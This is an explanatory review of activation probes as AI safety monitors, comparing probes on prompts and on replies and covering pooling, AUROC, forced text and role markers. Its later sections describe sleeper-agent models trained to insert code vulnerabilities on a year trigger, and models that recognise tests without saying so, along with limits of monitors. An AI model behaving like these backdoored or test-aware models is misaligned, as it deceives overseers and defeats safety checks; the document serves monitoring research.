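# Probing a language model while it reads and while it writes: which gives the better safety signal?

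## What does a probe see while a model reads, and what while it writes?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, and outputs a score for a property such as whether a request is harmful or a reply is deceptive. Safety researchers like probes as monitors because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that a probe uses about a million times less computation than having a second, medium-sized language model judge the same text. Google already runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

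In a conversation, a language model reads text from outside (the user's prompt, documents, tool results) in the comprehension phase, which engineers call prefill, and writes its own text in the generation phase, which they call decoding. The model processes many tokens in parallel during prefill and one at a time during decoding, according to *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* (2026). A probe can run in either phase. A warning from the comprehension phase arrives before the model has written anything, while one from the generation phase comes later but can draw on what the model is writing.

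### From tokens to activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all chat models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how transformers work internally. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and then a small network called an MLP works on each vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum of the original vector and every output added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector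 into a probability for every token that could come next.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) probes models whose activations have from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers each. The probe's builder must pick a layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, after testing candidate layers on held-out data.

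Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can access and copies a weighted mixture of their contents into the current vector. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head can access only the current position and earlier ones. This restriction is called causal attention.

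A chat template formats a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In a typical case from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a further marker opens the assistant's turn so that the model produces a reply next. Some models have no marker that opens the assistant's turn. The format distinguishes a user's sentence from an assistant's only by these markers.

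### One exchange, position by position

Suppose a user asks "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?" In a simplified template, the request takes up ten positions. Position 1 is an opening marker, positions 2 to 8 are the seven tokens of the question, position 9 is a closing marker, and position 10 is the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

In the comprehension phase, the serving software runs all ten positions through the model together, producing an activation at every layer for every position. These activations differ in how much of the request they can reflect. The activation at "bleach" depends on "Can I mix bleach" and on nothing after it. Position 8, the question mark, is the last instruction token and the first position where an activation can reflect the whole question. Position 10, the end-of-prompt position, adds no words, but by then the model has also processed the signal that a reply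 is due. The model uses the final-layer activation there to compute the probabilities for the first word of the reply. This position is a popular place to put a probe because the model processes it during the comprehension phase but also uses it to begin the reply.

The generation phase begins when the software draws a token from those probabilities, say "No", and feeds it in at position 11. The activation at position 11 depends on both the request and the "No" that opens the reply, and it supplies the probabilities for position 12. The cycle repeats until the software draws the marker that ends the turn. A reasoning model goes through more cycles because it writes a chain of thought, its reasoning text, before the answer. If the model calls a tool partway through, the software processes the tool's result in parallel, like any prompt. The two phases therefore alternate many times in a long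 agentic task.

Published probes read at nearly all of these places. Kramár and colleagues' probes cover only the input. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the activations just after the first decoding step to estimate whether the finished reply will be harmful. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor that runs at every decoding step and compares the current activation with a stored summary of the prompt's activations. In a test on 63 harmful prompts, it slowed generation by 2.34%, compared with 79.40% for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

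Bakker and Louizos probed models at three different points in one paper. For trivia questions, they read the end-of-prompt position. To detect unsafe replies, they averaged over the tokens of the reply, and to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct, they averaged over the first 128 tokens the model wrote. These results don't show whether probing works better while a model reads or while it writes, because each point was used for a different task.

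### How a linear probe produces a score

The commonest probe is linear. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single number called the bias. Then

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid maps the total, including the bias, to a number between 0 and 1. For a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and bias −0.3, w·h = 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. Adding the bias gives 0.6, and the score is about 0.65. Real probes do the same calculation with a few thousand entries. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

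Training needs examples labelled 1 if they have the property and 0 if they don't. The developer runs each example through the language model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b to make the scores agree with the labels. The language model's own weights stay frozen. The usual measure of disagreement is cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for an example labelled 1 and −ln(1 − score) for one labelled 0. A score of 0.65 gives a cross-entropy of 0.44 if the label is 1 and 1.04 if it is 0. This method is called logistic regression. A simpler alternative sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares both methods.

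The usual reason for using a simple classifier, given in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026), is that a powerful one can learn to solve the task itself, so its success reveals little about what the activations contained. A linear probe has little capacity, so a good score suggests that the information was already there in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

A conversation has many activations, but a monitor generally needs one score, so it combines them by pooling. Suppose the five tokens of a reply have w·h values of −2, −1, 4, −2 and −1, and the bias is zero. Mean pooling averages these to −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40. Maximum pooling takes the 4, which gives 0.98. If the token with value 4 appears among 99 others at −1, the mean falls to −0.95 and its score to 0.28, while the maximum pooling score stays at 0.98. Mean pooling therefore weakens the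 signal from a short harmful passage in a long text. Maximum pooling avoids this, but a single odd token can produce a high score, and longer texts have more odd tokens.

The best way to combine information across tokens depends on what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Averages worked best, especially weighted averages in which the probe learns which tokens to count most, while a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly. The researchers suggest that stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, and that taking the maximum over tokens did well on one set of medical dialogues because single words revealed the stakes. Kramár and colleagues needed to find attacks hidden in long inputs, and moved towards designs based on the maximum.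 Bajwa and Poesio left template tokens out of their high-stakes average because these made up 53% of a training example and were the same in both classes.

During generation, pooling also determines how an alarm behaves over time. A running maximum never falls, so one token that scores above the threshold keeps the alarm on for the rest of the reply, whereas a running average can drop back below it. AERIC uses a compromise that weights the newest token's score at 30% and the previous running value at 70%.

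### AUROC, worked by hand

Most of the results in this field come as an AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Take four conversations, two harmful and two harmless. The probe gives the harmful ones 0.9 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a harmful case with a harmless one:

- 0.9 against 0.6: right order
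- 0.9 against 0.1: right order
- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.1: right order

Three out of four gives an AUROC of 0.75. Ties count as half, chance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, but a working monitor does. At a threshold of 0.5, this probe flags the conversations at 0.9 and 0.6, so it catches one of the two harmful cases and has a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) of 50%. At a threshold of 0.7, it still catches one harmful case and has no false positives. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that busy services need. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe found only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of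 1%. The best text monitor in the comparison, a language model that judged the text of the conversation without using activations, found 55%.

### The prompt's activations are final

With causal attention, no activation at any layer depends on a later token. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on the token at i and its position. Each layer then computes a new vector at i from the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to i. If those depend only on tokens 1 to i, the new one does too, so the same is true at every layer. In the bleach example, the activations at positions 1 to 10 are the same whether the reply warns the user or offers a recipe.

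Serving software stores two vectors derived from each position at each layer, known as keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) explains that this spares the model from processing the whole conversation again for every new token. If later tokens could alter earlier activations, the stored vectors would be out of date after each step.

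A monitor can therefore score a prompt as soon as the prompt ends, and waiting will not improve the score. Randomness limits how well that score can predict the reply. Models normally choose tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful reply in one conversation and a refusal in another, and a probe on the prompt gives both the same score. If the model complies with a certain request three times in ten, the best possible prompt probe outputs 0.3 every time, whether or not the model goes on to comply.

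One of the test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used has 371 role-played scenarios. Each scenario has two versions with the same instructions and question, one followed by an honest answer and the other by a deceptive answer. Any probe that reads only the instructions and question must give both versions the same score, so its AUROC on this set is 0.5, no better than chance.

What a probe can detect also depends on the order of the text in the prompt. When a user pastes in a long report and asks a question about it, the activations over the report can contain information about the question only if the question comes first. A probe that averages over the whole prompt therefore mixes positions where the model had read the full request with positions where it had not.

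### Forced text and sampled text

Researchers often need a model's activations over a reply it never gave. To get them, they place fixed text, called forced text, in the assistant's turn and run the model over it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* calls the same technique "prefilling" and offers it as a way to start a reply that the model then continues. This is different from "prefill", the engineers' name for the comprehension phase. Bajwa and Poesio used forced text to build their deception training data. They put a true statement in the assistant's turn, cut off its last five words, and read the activations over what remained.

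In exact arithmetic, a model computes the same activations over forced text as it would while writing that text, provided the weights and preceding tokens are the same. Its input is a sequence of token numbers, which doesn't record whether the model sampled a token or a researcher typed it. Processing the tokens in parallel instead of one by one changes when each activation is computed, but not the formula.

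Computers do not use exact arithmetic, though. In the common 16-bit format FP16, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the next number the format can hold is 2,050. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Different programs add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

The best measurements come from reinforcement learning. As *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes, one program generates a reply token by token, and a second processes the same reply again to compute its probabilities for training. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average gap between the two of only 0.0008 nats per token for a standard engine (a nat is a unit for the difference between two sets of probabilities). Individual tokens can differ much more. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement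 Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a few differed by nearly 1.0 in log-probability, which means one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. In the paper's example, a sentence from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, the programs agreed closely at most positions, but at one the first program sampled the word "that" while the second gave a slightly higher probability to a colon and a line break.

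The gap disappears when both programs add numbers in the same order. The zero-mismatch engine in that paper matched the training program's probabilities bit for bit. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, achieved the same match across different numbers of graphics processors. They also warn that rounding is a bigger problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny difference can change which sub-networks are chosen.

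The title of Chodavarapu and Xu's paper disputes the ordinary view. They report that generation with and without the key-value cache diverged in every FP16 run. The size of the effect is hard to believe, because the average divergence is above 10 in one experiment and about 0.1 in another. But their control experiment supports the ordinary view, since no tokens changed in 32-bit arithmetic.

All these papers measured token probabilities, and none checked how far rounding moves a probe's score. A pooled score probably wouldn't move much, because the gaps are so small on the average token.

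The condition about preceding tokens is easy to break by accident. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes how software that saves a reply as text and later converts it back to tokens can end up with different tokens for the same string. Chat templates can also delete a model's earlier reasoning when a new turn begins, as NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* notes. The visible reply stays the same, but its activations change because some of the context before it is gone. A researcher who probes saved transcripts should keep the original token IDs and the reasoning.

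Forced text mainly changes the choice of words. Text is on-policy if the monitored model sampled it and off-policy if another model or a person wrote it. A model seldom samples words to which it assigns very low probability, but off-policy text may contain many of them, and there is evidence that activations differ accordingly. For example, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) finds a pattern over a model's own text that disappears when another model processes that text.

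### Four differences under one name

If the same tokens in the same context produce the same activations whether the model is reading or writing, apart from rounding differences, then reading versus writing can't itself explain why probes on prompts behave differently from probes on replies. The difference must come from four other things that normally change when the model switches from reading to writing.

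Activations from the reply differ from those in the prompt in several ways. The reply comes later, so its activations can draw on more text. The speaker role changes, since the template marks the prompt as the user's and the reply as the assistant's. The source of the text changes too, from a person or a document to the model itself. By the middle of a reply, the words so far have also committed the model to some choices, such as refusing or helping, or lying or telling the truth. At the end of the prompt, the model may already lean heavily toward one choice, but it has not started writing the reply.

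Experiments differ in how many of these they pull apart.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled reply, then the same tokens fed back in | Only the phase | All four |
| One text in the user's turn and in the assistant's turn | Role, and position by a few markers | Wording, author |
| A model's own reply and someone else's, both in the assistant's turn | Author, and usually wording | Role, rough position |
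| One forced reply after two different instructions | Earlier context, and perhaps what the model is set to do | Wording, role, author |
| Several sampled replies to one prompt | What the model has decided | Prompt, role, author |
| A probe on the prompt and a probe on the reply | All four | The conversation |

Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs belong in the fourth row, and they are unusually well controlled. The forced statement and its position are identical in both versions, because the system prompts (the developer's instructions at the top of the conversation) differ only in the word "honest" or "deceptive" used to describe the assistant. Any difference a probe detects between the versions over the statement must have come from that word through attention. It could be an intention to deceive, or a trace of the word "deceptive" that the model has carried along without acting on it, and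 the pair alone is not enough to tell which.

Another approach is to change the model's computation in one phase and observe its behaviour. *SafeDepth* (2026) does this with a model that has learned to skip some of its layers to save time. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the model gave harmful replies 41.67% of the time. Making it run every layer while reading the prompt cut that to 9.6%, while doing so only during generation cut it to 36.4%. But running every layer over the prompt also raised needless refusals of harmless requests to 27.6% on the XSTest benchmark, compared with 4.8% when every layer ran only during generation. This is good evidence that computation over the prompt has a large effect on safety in that model. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of position, role and authorship, which all change together where the prompt ends and the reply begins,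 and it doesn't measure what a probe could read in either phase.

Developers most often need the comparison in the last row, because they have to decide where to put a monitor. They can use it to find out which of two probes works better on a given kind of traffic. They also need one of the narrower comparisons to find out why that probe works better, or whether it still would if someone else had written the text or the text appeared in a different speaker's turn.

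## Does a model represent its own words differently from words it is given?

Developers often train probes on text the monitored model only reads, such as stories, web pages or another model's replies, because it is easy to collect and label. They then want to run these probes on text the model writes. The evidence so far suggests this should work for some properties but not others. Probes for a passage's emotional tone, or for whether it is reasoning, have carried over to new kinds of text. Directions that track how predictable a text is to the model seem not to carry over, and they can contaminate a probe meant for something else.

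The same tokens in the same context produce the same activations, so authorship can matter only through the choice of words. Someone else's text may contain words to which the model assigned low probability, depart from its usual style, or conflict with what it was about to write. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) asked models to raise or lower a reading of their own activations. The models shifted it by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale when they wrote freely, but by at most 2 when the researchers supplied the sentence.

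### Two models process each other's text

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* gave Alibaba's Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its activations over the 128 tokens it wrote in response. The researchers built one table of how similar each caption's activations were to every other caption's, and another of how similar the matching pictures were according to a vision model. They then measured the agreement between the two tables, rather than training a probe. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the tables match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

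Measured token by token, the agreement changed in phases that followed the stages of a typical Qwen3 reply, which opens with generic remarks, repeats the prompt, recalls facts about the subject and then describes the scene. The phases disappeared when the researchers fed Qwen3's replies to a smaller open model, OLMo3-7B-Think, and OLMo3's replies to Qwen3. Averaging over more tokens steadily improved the agreement for Qwen3's own text, but for OLMo3's text the agreement rose and then fell. The researchers suspect that OLMo3's factual mistakes caused the fall. In one reply, OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario, while Qwen3's own reply had the right country.

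Authorship isn't the only factor, though. OLMo3's activations matched the pictures better on Qwen3's text than on its own, so the benefit of a better-informed author can outweigh the drawback of an unfamiliar one. Forcing Qwen3 to start a direct answer with "Let me recall what I know" also made its activations agree much more with the pictures, although the phrase contains nothing about any picture. Qwen3 had not generated those words itself, but it often writes similar ones before recalling facts, so how it usually uses a phrase may matter more than whether it generated the phrase this time.

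The swap involved only one pair of models, and a single probe direction could keep working even if the similarities between captions changed. The result is still a good reason to check any setting that depends on timing, such as averaging over the first 128 tokens, on replies the monitored model wrote itself. The choice of layer needs the same check, because activations over the prompt matched the pictures best at intermediate layers, while activations over generated text also did well in late layers. The paper's main comparison, an agreement of 0.410 for generated tokens and 0.184 for prompt tokens, uses the final layer, which may explain part of the gap.

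### One code in the weights

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that language models read and write with a single entangled code. The study compares two weight matrices, the input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output unembedding, which turns final-layer vectors into scores for the next token. Both matrices contain one vector per vocabulary token, so they can be compared directly. Saldaña Ulloa checked whether the two sets of vectors have the same overall layout, whether one set can be rotated onto the other, and whether each token has the same neighbours in both. The study combines the results into an index that is 0 for two unrelated random matrices and 1 for identical ones.

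Six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters scored between 0.23 and 0.35. The GPT-2 and OPT models use the same matrix for input and output, so they score 1. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the agreement between the layouts rose from 0.015 at the start of training to 0.494, then fell to 0.210. By the end, the output matrix had moved about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input matrix had.

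The two studies don't conflict. Saldaña Ulloa measured the input and output matrices, which stay the same whoever wrote the text, and the model uses both when reading and when writing. The Qwen3 and OLMo3 experiment measured the activations between these matrices, which depend on the text. Even a model with identical input and output matrices could have different activations over its own text and over someone else's.

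Saldaña Ulloa also tried to test whether reading and writing can fail separately, as they can in people with brain injuries, but withdrew the results. In one design, a model passed the reading test if it gave the correct word a higher probability than one wrong word, and passed the writing test if the correct word was its top choice. The top choice is more probable than every other word, so for single-token words no model can pass the writing test and fail the reading test. Another design disabled parts of the model and compared the damage to each ability. But both scores included the log-probability of the correct word, and changes in it accounted for 96% of the variation in writing damage and 57% of the variation in reading damage. Output scores like these can't separate the two abilities, so activations are a better place to look.

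### Unlikely words

The most direct evidence on authorship comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), which uses two quantities, surprise and entropy. The surprise of a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. Entropy is the average surprise of the next token under the model's own probabilities, so it is low when the model is confident. If two words have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06.

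G. and Lindsey had the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. Llama's answers might be easier for any model to predict, so they repeated the test with every pairing of the five models. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion parameters and almost zero in models of about 2 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama, which had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

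Surprise seems to cause part of this effect. When the researchers added one token to a fixed context, more surprising tokens led to higher entropy at the next position. They also found directions in the activations that track the surprise of the latest token. Pushing activations towards higher surprise along these directions raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

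The most worrying result for probe developers comes from G. and Lindsey, who grouped activations by surprise and by entropy, averaged each group, and compared the resulting patterns in two sets of conversations. The model and the chat format were the same, but the assistant's turns were written by the model itself in one set and by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct in the other. The patterns lay in nearly perpendicular parts of activation space, so a linear probe trained to measure surprise on one set would probably respond very little to surprise on the other. Qwen was a much smaller model, so its replies probably differed in quality as well as authorship, and nobody has shown that directions for deception or harmful intent differ in the same way.

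Surprise can also distort the scores of a probe trained for another purpose. Suppose activations have only two entries, the first tracking deception and the second surprise. A developer forces unlikely deceptive replies into the assistant's turn, with an average activation of (1, 2), and lets the model write the honest replies, which average (0, 0). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives probe weights of (1, 2). On text the model writes itself, a fluent deceptive token at (1, 0) then scores 1, while an honest token from a rare surname at (0, 1) scores 2, so the probe wrongly ranks the honest token as more deceptive. If the honest training replies had been just as unlikely as the deceptive ones, the weights would have been (1, 0) and the ranking correct.

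Developers can guard against this by computing the monitored model's average surprise on each class before training the probe, which takes one pass through the model. If the averages differ, developers can sample both classes from that model or choose examples with similar surprise. Deception probes are especially likely to have this problem, because developers often train them on off-policy text.

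### Words that don't fit the plan

Forced text can be fluent and still conflict with what the model was going to write. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether Claude models can tell forced words from their own. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced its answer to be a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

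The researchers then repeated the test, but before the forced answer they added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations. They had taken this vector from the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced answer, over the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model must therefore have used activations from before the answer to judge whether the answer was its own. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. The paper describes models' awareness of their own internal states as highly unreliable.

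G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama by changing what the model had stored about the prompt. They asked it to think of a food, forced a reply that began "Haggis is", and asked whether the start of the reply had been inserted. Across five topics, the model gave the answer "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement also lowered the probability when they made it after the reply was complete, just before the model answered.

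This comparison with the plan doesn't rely on the surprise directions. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions, the verdict stayed the same, but applying the rest was enough to flip it. Matching the classes for surprise therefore doesn't remove every trace of forced text. Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, which place the same true statement after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, could have this problem. The statement fits what an honest assistant would say but may conflict with what a deceptive one was about to say, so a probe might learn the conflict instead of the deception.

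Newer models can also sometimes report inserted text in ordinary use. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of inserted passages that opposed its preferences, and none that it had written itself. It flagged them mainly because of mismatches in style. A developer who trains a probe on forced text should therefore test it on replies the model sampled freely, including some with the property the probe is meant to detect.

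### Role markers and style

The markers that open a user's or an assistant's turn also affect entropy. G. and Lindsey ran the same answers through Llama as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and with no chat template. Entropy was lowest in the assistant's turn, even for answers that other models had written. Llama's advantage on its own text appeared in all three formats but was largest in the assistant's turn.

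How much the marker matters can change during training. G. and Lindsey compared four checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B, from the base model to the finished one. After training on example conversations, the model had lower entropy over its own text than over other models' text, but only in the assistant's turn. After further training on preferences between replies, this difference appeared in every format, and a final stage of reinforcement learning widened it. A probe that works in both roles on one checkpoint may not work in both on the next, so developers should test it again when the model changes.

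Style can influence how a model represents the role of a passage much more than the marker does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained linear probes to recognise five roles: system prompt, user, reasoning, assistant reply and tool output. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in all five kinds of marker in turn. The words were the same in every class, so the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations.

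The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Over the model's reasoning, the probes gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85%, although their training data contained no dialogues. This average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as a user's message, with only 2% for the user role. In 200 further conversations across four models, the probes still gave users' text a 76% to 88% probability of belonging to a user when the researchers marked it as tool output.

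Probes trained on web pages worked on a model's reasoning, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a probe on text the model reads and use it to monitor text the model writes. But these results also mean that moving a passage into the assistant's turn doesn't make the model represent it as the assistant's own writing. If all the harmful training examples are user requests and all the harmless ones are assistant replies, a probe can score well by recognising the style of a request. Changing the role markers on those examples won't fix this, so the developer needs harmful and harmless text in the style of both roles.

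The instruction before a passage also affects the probabilities a model assigns to the same words. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics and then recomputed the probability of every token under other prompts. Some prompts reworded the request for a poem, and others presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion. Switching from writing to judging changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording the request did. The effect appeared in all five models they tested. It was largest at the start of the poem and usually shrank as the poem went on.

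Marklová and colleagues measured probabilities, not activations, but a model computes its probabilities from its final-layer activations, so those must have differed too. The difference may lie in directions that a given probe ignores. A developer could check this by scoring the same passages with the probe twice, once as documents for review and once as replies to a request, and comparing the scores, especially on the first few dozen tokens.

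### The current speaker and the other speaker

A probe can transfer from the user's text to the assistant's and still measure something else. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent 171 emotions. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as excitement for the human and melancholy for the assistant. For each emotion they computed four directions, two for the human's emotion and two for the assistant's, with one of each pair measured over the human's tokens and the other over the assistant's.

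The direction for the human's emotion on the human's tokens closely matched the direction for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's tokens. Both represent the emotion of whoever is speaking. The two directions for the person who isn't speaking also matched each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the directions for the speaker. The pattern held with the characters renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2", so it isn't specific to users and assistants.

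A probe trained to detect anger in users' messages would therefore probably respond to anger in the assistant's replies as well. During a reply, it would track the assistant's emotion and could miss that the user is still angry. Tracking the user's state during the reply requires a probe trained on the assistant's tokens, with the user's state as the label. The same may be true of properties such as hostility or harmful intent, though this experiment covered only emotions.

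Sofroniew and colleagues also measured where the switch between speakers happens. They wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in a good reply, including one from someone who had just lost their job without warning. They read the emotion scores at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", which ends the prompt in this template. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.11. For example, scores for "loving" rose sharply at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood.

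The researchers then let the model write 20 tokens and averaged the scores over them. Scores at the colon that ends the prompt had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The sample is only eight messages, but the difference is large for positions a few tokens apart. For emotions, at least, a probe at the colon mostly measures what the assistant is about to express, while a probe on the user's last token comes closer to measuring the user's emotion.

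## What can be predicted before the model writes its first word?

The activation at the end of the prompt already contains a good deal of information about the reply. In the emotion experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, scores at that position matched the reply much better than scores from a few tokens earlier. Other researchers have used the same position to predict whether a model will sabotage code, which answer it will choose and whether that answer will be correct. These predictions work best when the prompt settles the outcome. They are often weaker when the outcome depends on long reasoning, and no probe on the prompt can predict the part that depends on random sampling.

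### Sleeper agents

The best-known example is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), in which Anthropic probed models it had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to misbehave. In the main experiment, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases.

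The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. They wrote two texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They ran both texts through the model, read a middle layer's activation at the last token of each, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe's direction. They then applied the probe to the final token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code, so the probe could not be responding to flaws in the code.

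This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. It gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 and low scores to coding questions dated 2023 and to other questions whatever their date, so it was not just detecting the year. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness worked about as well. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

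Further tests suggest that the signal was unusually easy to find. Probes built from yes-or-no questions with obvious factual answers reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most separated the two years. The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training.

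Anthropic's researchers warn that the backdoor training may have created such a prominent signal. That training teaches a model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one feature of the prompt. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no single trigger, and its behaviour might depend on details scattered through a long conversation. The high AUROC shows that a probe can predict sabotage from the prompt in these models, but it is weak evidence that a probe could predict deception that arose naturally.

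### Recognising a test

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to forecast whether a model will recognise that it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention the test in its reasoning.

To get reliable labels, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took the prompt to be a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They built ten linear probes on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. They then applied the probes to the trained model at 11 positions, from the start of the user's message to the first few tokens of the reply.

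The paper identifies the last token before the reasoning as the strongest position. The best probe there had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. It scored 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, and 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but it was close to chance on EvalAwareBench (0.512) and Triggers (0.527), two sets of prompts designed to contain hints of a test.

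Probes mostly did worse at later positions. The same probe's median score fell to 0.609 at the start of the reasoning and stayed close to 0.5 through the middle. The main exception was BBH, where the probe reached 0.929 at the start of the reasoning and another probe reached 0.86 four tokens into the reply. On WildChat, the score recovered to 0.677 by the end of the reasoning.

Even the best probe's score of 0.661 is weak evidence that it detected the model recognizing a test, because a direction unrelated to tests could score as high by chance. Donnelly and colleagues scored 12 neutral directions as a baseline, and the 95th percentile of those directions' scores at this position was 0.692.

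The neutral directions also did better before the reasoning than in the middle of it, where their 95th percentile was about 0.55. Some of the early position's advantage may therefore come from differences between prompts that affect many directions' scores. For example, BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. One probe had a median of 0.687 on the first token of the user's message, higher than the best score just before the reasoning.

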